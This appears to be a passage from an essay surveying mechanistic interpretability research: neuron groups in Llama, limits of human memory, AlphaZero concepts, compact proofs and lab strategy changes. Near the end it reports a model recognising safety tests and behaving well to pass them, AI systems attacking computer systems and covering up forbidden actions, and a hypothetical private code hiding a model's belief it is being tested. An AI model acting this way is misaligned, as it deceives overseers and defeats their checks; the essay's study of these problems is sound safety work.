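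Weak links are not always safe to ignore. In the omnigenic model of height, they add up to most of the inherited variation. Simon's simplification works only if the weak links have a small combined effect, or if an average can replace them.

### Do trained networks have levels?

The watchmaker story gives little reason to expect levels in a trained network. Training changes the weights slightly at each step and keeps the result, so it never has to start again after an interruption. Other reasons for separate parts also seem weaker for a network. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) explains that engineers prefer modular designs because they are cheaper to develop and easier to maintain, and that modularity in nature may help organisms adapt and survive damage. Training normally rewards a language model only for its output, so any separable parts are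 a by-product that researchers have to look for.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer that seemed to affect the predicted next token most. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would explain, and an algorithm divided the linked neurons into groups. On new prompts, they switched off each group to see whether the prediction changed. In a separate test, also on new prompts, they switched off nearly everything else in the same layers to see whether the group was enough to produce the prediction.

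One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without them, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The team measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. On random prompts ending in "an", the median was 4.99 when the team switched off the six neurons. When they kept those six, plus four that are nearly always active, and switched off the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

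Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. A single group explained 12 or more of the model's 32 layers on only 3.3% of prompts. Most groups did simple tasks. About 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", while fewer than 4% retrieved information or calculated. The latter include an eight-neuron group for addition, which may be the closest anyone has found to the 6502's adder. The search covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would have missed groups that work across several tokens.

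Researchers have also found separate parts for much broader functions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, searched three models for neurons that were active mainly on one of four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one kind, compared with 25% for an even split. In one model, switching off the 2% of neurons most specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than switching off random neurons did, which made the typical probability of the correct next token about 5,000 times lower. The loss on English text rose by only 0.013.

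When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the search with four groups of school subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons passed the 60% mark. The models still distinguished the subjects, since a simple classifier could identify them from the neurons' activity more than 85% of the time. The researchers think separate parts form only where the training text was already separate. Chinese and English use different tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures of text. Their labels also need some caution, because switching off the "code" neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points, even though those problems are in English.

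Looking for specialised neurons can miss parts that are combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + B and another's is A − B, where A depends on a sentence's grammar and B on its meaning. Both neurons respond to grammar and meaning, but half the sum of their activations is A and half the difference is B. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations. They took small networks trained on tasks from brain research and tried to damage performance on one task while sparing another. In one type of network, the damage scored 0.00 for selectivity when they switched off single neurons and 0.47 when they removed combinations of neurons.

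Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They tested the separation by checking which sentences looked similar in each part, but they did not remove a part to see which ability suffered. Someone has to name two functions before using the method, so it cannot list all of a model's parts.

Other results are mixed. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, split text and image classifiers into pieces and checked whether the pieces still agreed with the original network on borderline cases, where a small change to the input alters the answer. Text classifiers mostly passed, but image classifiers often failed. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found groups of components in Llama models, but these did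 not match psychologists' categories such as memory and language. Training only the components that seemed relevant to a skill worked no better than training the same number chosen at random.

Researchers have therefore found separable parts for very narrow jobs, such as choosing the word after "an", and for very broad ones, such as handling Chinese. For jobs between these extremes, they have mostly found parts that overlap. Models may have no separable parts at this middle level, or researchers may have missed them by looking for parts that match school subjects and psychologists' categories. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that neurons and layers are not natural places to divide a network, although the later work on neurons weakens that conclusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there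 is a single correct division. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules for different purposes, and researchers might likewise need one division to control a model's output and another to detect deception.

### Studying a model like an organism

If a language model resembles a cell more than a chip, researchers could borrow methods from biology. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend this for any sufficiently complex AI system. They think research on explaining AI has relied too much on separate tools for separate questions, such as which words in a loan application led to a refusal. Even many such answers together would not explain how the system works or let researchers predict what it will do in a new situation.

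Life scientists coordinate several kinds of work instead. They break a behaviour into simpler functions, find which part performs each one, interfere with that part to check, and revise their ideas as evidence comes in. Kästner and Crook's main example is the study of curve detection in the image model InceptionV1 by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. The researchers sorted neurons in the first five layers into families and traced how earlier neurons contributed to later ones. Some neurons might have been detecting particular curved objects, so the team tested them on artificial curves of different colours. Finally, one of them used the explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the network responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can explain how it combines simple filters into lines and lines into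 curves.

Rebuilding the part is a demanding test that biologists can rarely carry out. The example is favourable, though, because curves are easy to draw and the circuit is close to the input, and nobody has yet rebuilt the part of a model that writes a legal argument.

Kästner and Crook argue that AI researchers have advantages biologists lack. AI researchers know a model's architecture, training data and weights, can carry out almost any experiment with complete precision, and can choose to build models that are easier to study. Kästner and Crook make this argument in reply to the objection that biologists do not fully understand cells or brains either, and that the methods Jonas and Kording borrowed from neuroscience failed on a simple chip.

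### Do engineers' methods carry over?

Others doubt that the chip and software cases offer much guidance, because engineers build such systems to be understood. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that engineers understand the devices they make, but nobody understands how a neural network works. On this view, any theory of a network would be a vast catalogue of facts, and using it to predict an output would amount to running the network. Passing a test would therefore show only that the network can pass that test. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) says that trained networks differ from nearly all engineered systems because people cannot take a network apart and modify its pieces. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) draws the same contrast but adds that even living things are understandable at the right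 level of abstraction. Ten years of work on the minimal cell suggest that finding the right level can be slow.

The sceptics are right about many of the engineers' tools. Equivalence checking works because two descriptions of a chip have matching registers. Bisection works because Linux developers divide their changes into small steps and explain each one. Someone could search a model's saved training checkpoints in the same way to find when a behaviour appeared. But one training step changes a great many weights at once, with no explanation, so the search would end at a change nobody could interpret. It might still point to the training text that caused the change.

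Still, passing a test can be evidence about cases the test didn't cover. The six neurons for "an" worked on most of 8,000 randomly chosen prompts, and knowing what they do lets a researcher predict how the model will behave on others. Design doesn't guarantee understanding either, and engineered systems stay understandable because people keep working to make them so. Spectre went unnoticed in carefully designed processors for two decades, and the compiler Naur described lost its structure after new programmers took over.

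Experiments are easier to run on AI models than in biology. Anyone who has a model's weights can read every value inside it while it runs. They can also repeat a run exactly if they use the same random seed, software and hardware, whereas two cells with the same genome never behave identically. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons for "an" on 100 prompts. Removing any one neuron made almost no difference, which showed that the neurons back each other up. A similar test of six genes might require 64 genomes. At the minimal cell team's speed of just under three weeks each, building them one after another would take more than three years.

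But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their simulated 6502 and still learned little. Models also change faster than species do. A description of a gene stays useful for decades, while a company may replace a model within months, and the new model's neurons may not do the same jobs. Kästner and Crook hope that discoveries about one model will often apply to others, since networks that perform the same difficult tasks may end up working in similar ways.

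Researchers also quickly reach a point where they can't run every experiment, even if each one is easy. A group of 128 neurons, the largest size that Shilov and colleagues allowed, has 2<sup>128</sup> combinations. That is as many as there are pairs of 64-bit numbers, and no chip maker could ever test all of those. Researchers can safely skip nearly all the combinations only if most of the neurons barely affect one another, which is Simon's condition again.

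## Is human memory what limits understanding of large models?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety doubts that easy experiments will be enough, because he thinks any faithful explanation of a large model would be too long for a person to use. If he is right, human memory would still limit understanding even after researchers had identified all of a model's parts.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

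Hendrycks made this case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An advanced model's abilities are stored in its weights, which fill terabytes.
2. People want an explanation they can hold in short-term memory, which means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same work.
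4. Such a short explanation must therefore leave things out, especially rare cases that follow no simple rule.
5. Rare cases are often where the risks are.

Hendrycks concludes that an explanation short enough to understand would miss much of what matters for safety, and that the field should assume mechanistic interpretability will not succeed.

A one-kilobyte paragraph describing a one-terabyte model would be a billion times smaller than the model. Suppose we write in it that the model refuses to explain how to make poisons. That might be true in 9,999 out of 10,000 conversations where someone asks. An attacker would look for the exception, which might be a request disguised as a chemistry exam.

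People often can't explain their own choices either. Hendrycks gives the example of a driver who picks one parking space over the next because of many small influences, most of them unconscious. If a model's decisions are like this, explaining one would be like explaining why one sister is taller than another. Many small influences produce the difference, and the only short and accurate answer is their total effect.

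Hendrycks prefers to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. For example, researchers can find a pattern associated with honesty and strengthen it. But a pattern that summarises thousands of neurons leaves out rare cases, so the fourth step also counts against this approach, at least as a way of explaining a model. Hendrycks could reply that people can use such a pattern to control a model without explaining it, and can test directly whether the control works.

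### Looking things up

The argument rules out a short, complete summary of a model, but nobody has one for the Linux kernel or the classification of finite simple groups either. People who work on them look up the part they need, and a searchable record of a model could be used the same way.

Such a record might not be very long by the standards of large engineering projects. If a model has 10 million neurons and each has a 20-word description, the record is 200 million words long. The Linux kernel's 31.4 million lines of code are about the same length, if a line averages about six words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person could read the whole record in about 6.7 years. A hundred people could divide it up and finish in less than a month.

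The connections between neurons are a much bigger problem. Ten million neurons form about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> pairs, and one person would need about 33 million working years to read 20 words about each. So the record is useful only if people can ignore nearly all of the pairs.

Researchers can often answer a local question, such as why a model said "Austin", without knowing what every neuron does. They can use software to pick out the neurons that affected the answer most, then read descriptions of those neurons and examine the connections between them.

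A record can also include the rare cases that a summary leaves out. Describing a neuron takes no more than 20 words, whether it fires once in a billion tokens or in every sentence. But whoever describes the neuron has to find text that makes it fire, and the text they choose can mislead them. Hendrycks mentions a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly. The pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

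Hendrycks's other examples are similar. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision, but in a 2020 paper, some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. These explanations were short enough to remember, but they were wrong or incomplete, so they would have misled even a reader with a perfect memory.

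### Ideas that people might never grasp

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, makes a stronger claim. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022), he suggests that some of the concepts machines use may be impossible for people to understand, however long they study them.

Schwartz's main example is the top quark, a particle that decays almost immediately. Physicists traditionally recognised top quarks by looking for signs in the debris, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated collisions do this much better. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but these never work as well as the network itself, and Schwartz expects the gap to grow. He thinks people value symmetries in physics partly because they make the subject easier to think about. A machine might use more powerful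 concepts that nobody could learn.

Mario Krenn and colleagues argued that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz replied that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. He compared a cat's 10 trillion synapses and a person's 100 trillion with the 540 billion weights of PaLM, a Google language model, and noted that such models were growing about tenfold a year.

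These numbers don't show that a larger network uses concepts people can't learn, since it might just contain more facts of a familiar kind. People, unlike cats, can also write things down, invent notation and ask experts. The best way to find out whether people can learn a machine's concepts is to try to teach them some.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. At each position, a layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of numbers, *z*. The team compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that satisfied this condition at each step:

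*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For example, if *z* is (2, 5, 1) for the preferred moves and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected ones, then *v* = (0, 1, 0) gives 5 and 3. To keep each concept simple, the team chose the *v* whose numbers had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. For concepts about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

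The team kept a concept only if it contained information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people. The concept also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn to use it from examples.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. The test had three stages, each with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved the puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

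| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it back. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, which let White sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called the detour "clever" after seeing the calculation. On that concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

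The players got no written definitions of the concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The players seem to have learned from examples, as chess players normally learn chunks. So an expert may still be able to learn a concept whose explanation won't fit in a paragraph, although each new pattern takes practice.

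The experiment was very small. The fourth player saw about 16 puzzles at each stage, so that player's improvement amounted to a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

The study is evidence that people can learn some of a machine's own concepts. But the team had kept only concepts that it could teach to another AI system, and the players still missed more than half of the final puzzles in total. Schwartz could be right about some of the concepts that the team filtered out.

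### Problems that are hard for any reader

Someone who could hold all of a model's weights in mind at once might still be unable to answer some questions about it. Computers can already store all the weights, but some questions about a network are still too hard for computers to answer.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the problem of finding a small circuit that is sufficient, meaning that it gives the same output as the whole network. They considered two versions:

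- **Local:** is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the network on one particular input?
- **Global:** is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output on every possible input?

They proved that both problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

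One of those other problems is finding a large group of people at a party who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any party into a neural network. The network has one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. A party with 1,000 guests and 50,000 such pairs becomes a network with 51,002 neurons. The network has a sufficient circuit of 212 neurons exactly when some group of 20 guests all know each other. There are about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> possible groups of 20, so a computer can't check them all one by one.

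The team also proved that finding an approximate answer can be too hard, and that looking only for small circuits does not remove the difficulty in general. They defined the problems so that the results apply to any method, so neither a better memory nor a more intelligent AI system would get around these limits.

But these results describe worst cases, and the proofs use artificial networks. Finding circuits in a trained language model may be much easier. Checking whether two arbitrary digital circuits always give the same output is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet Intel's engineers routinely compare two descriptions of a chip. They can do this because the descriptions have matching registers, which let them divide the work. Researchers also don't usually need the smallest possible circuit, because a reasonably small one can be informative.

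Answers to the local version are also much easier to check, even when finding a circuit is equally hard in both versions. A researcher can check a circuit proposed for one input by running the circuit and the full network once each, but nobody knows a fast general way to check that a circuit matches the network on every input.

### What a global claim would have to say

Proving a claim about all of a model's behaviour also requires stating the claim precisely. Suppose a company wants proof that its assistant will never reveal a password. It could specify that the output never contains the password's eight characters in order, which software can easily check for any one output. But the assistant could still reveal the password by writing it backwards, spelling it with the first letters of eight sentences, or describing which keys to press.

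The company would have to define "reveal" so that it covers all these cases without forbidding harmless sentences. If the definition missed a case, the proof could be correct and the password could still leak, as data did with Spectre. Claims that a model is honest or never manipulates anyone are even harder to define. Someone with a perfect memory would have the same problem, because people first have to decide what they want the words to mean.

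### When AI writes the explanation

People could have AI systems read the model and explain it, as Goodfire did with Qwen3.6's neurons. But then they need a way to check the explanations. Anyone can run Lean's proof checker on a proof from an untrusted source, but there is no equivalent for an explanation such as "this neuron detects sarcasm". A second AI system can test whether the explanation predicts when the neuron fires, but only on text that someone has chosen. If it is similar to the system that wrote the explanation, it may make the same mistakes.

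Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, because training rewards the two models only for rebuilding the original numbers accurately. In principle, they could develop a private code in which "a sunny afternoon" means that the model being studied thinks it is being tested. The rebuilt numbers would still be accurate, but the description would mislead anyone who read it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. They also gave the method to AI agents investigating a model trained to misbehave. The agents did better than the alternatives the team tested, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is a useful test because the researchers knew the answer, as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502. But a fault deliberately trained into a model may be easier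 to find than an unintended one.

A more reliable check would turn the explanation into a claim that a machine can verify.

### Compact proofs

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on how often the transformers were right.

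The simplest way to prove such a limit is to test every input. For a list of four numbers that can each take 64 values, that means testing 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, lists. A proof can be much shorter if it uses an explanation of how the network works. Suppose the network copies the number to which it gives the most attention. If larger numbers always get enough extra attention, a proof may only need to compare the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of values and show that the comparisons cover every list.

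The length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore test the explanation it is based on. A vague explanation makes the proof longer because it leaves many cases to check separately, and an inaccurate one produces a weak guarantee or no proof at all. If the explanation is good, a computer can check the proof even if no person understands the proof.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of writing such proofs on 151 small transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The main difficulty was the many small errors that the explanations did not account for. Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are random, many will cancel out, and the total will typically be no more than about 0.1. But a proof can't assume they are random, so it has to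 allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross applied the idea to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so only 14,400 pairs to test. Checking their proof took about a third as long as testing every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

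These tasks are tiny compared with language. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens. Testing them all is impossible, so a short proof would be far more valuable for a language model than for these small networks. But a language model has many more places where unexplained errors can build up. Every input in the small tasks also has a definite right answer, unlike most requests to a chatbot.

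### Estimating failures without waiting for them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is trying to estimate a model's failure rate without proving an exact limit on it. Researchers usually estimate this rate by running the model on many inputs and counting the failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that ARC instead wants to calculate it from the model's weights and a description of the inputs.

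A single neuron can illustrate the difference. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total therefore follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is 5 / √(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by testing random inputs would take about 21,000 input pairs to get a typical error of 1%.

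Calculation has a much larger advantage over random testing when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails only when 30 independent conditions are all true, and each is true half the time. The chance of failure is 1 in 2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure. Someone who understood the conditions could calculate the risk without ever seeing a failure.

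This calculation would be badly wrong if the conditions tended to occur together. Winer warns that researchers can make the same kind of mistake by studying a model one neuron at a time. No single neuron can be deceptive, because deception depends on how neurons interact. ARC therefore wants to divide the calculation into simple pieces that can't combine to produce something harmful, and many of its methods add up terms that should be uncorrelated.

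ARC hopes to detect new structure in a model as it forms during training, and to use that structure to improve the estimate of the model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until that estimate was acceptably low. No person would need to read an explanation of the model at any stage.

ARC has had some success with multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. Its method estimates a network's average output on random inputs, and when the network's weights are random, it is on average more efficient than sampling. Training makes weights far from random, so estimating the behaviour of a trained language model is much harder.

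Winer lists several things that ARC still needs, including ways to detect structure during training and to handle the inputs that real users send. ARC also needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good an output is, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. So ARC's plan doesn't depend on human memory, but someone still has to specify what good behaviour means.

### Why two laboratories changed course

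Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made towards that goal, and current techniques had trouble with large models that reason at length and use tools. They also wanted their work to be useful within about ten years.

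Some of their reasons concern the models themselves. They mention superposition and self-repair, where other parts of a model make up for a part that researchers switch off. Self-repair makes the effects of a single change hard to interpret, as redundant genes did in the minimal cell. Other reasons concern the methods. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and improved how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity without knowing how accurate they needed to be. The team expected detectors built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this mostly turned out to be wrong.

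One reason does concern human thinking, though it is a problem of judgment, not memory. Nanda and colleagues say researchers can easily fool themselves into believing they have made progress. The remedy is to check the work independently, and they recommend tasks with a clear result, such as finding a hidden goal that another team has trained into a model.

The team also thinks that partial understanding is often enough. Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Using just one pair of prompts, Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had learned that the original result was misleading without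 being close to a complete explanation of the model.

Nanda had already moved in this direction in interviews recorded in July 2025. The podcast host Rob Wiblin summarized him as saying that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should help people manage, if imperfectly, as long as they also use other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more attention to safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

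The first reason Lindsey gives is that people need interpretability for safety work on current models. The second is that models may increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing. The third is that AI systems have done harmful things, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. None of these reasons depends on how much a person can remember.

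In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter criticized the change of course, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that expecting results within ten years discourages fundamental discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps.

DeepMind's team did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and money. One of the team's reasons against it may have weakened since December 2025, if Cammarata is right about superposition. Researchers would still have to deal with self-repair and with models that use other software to work through long tasks.
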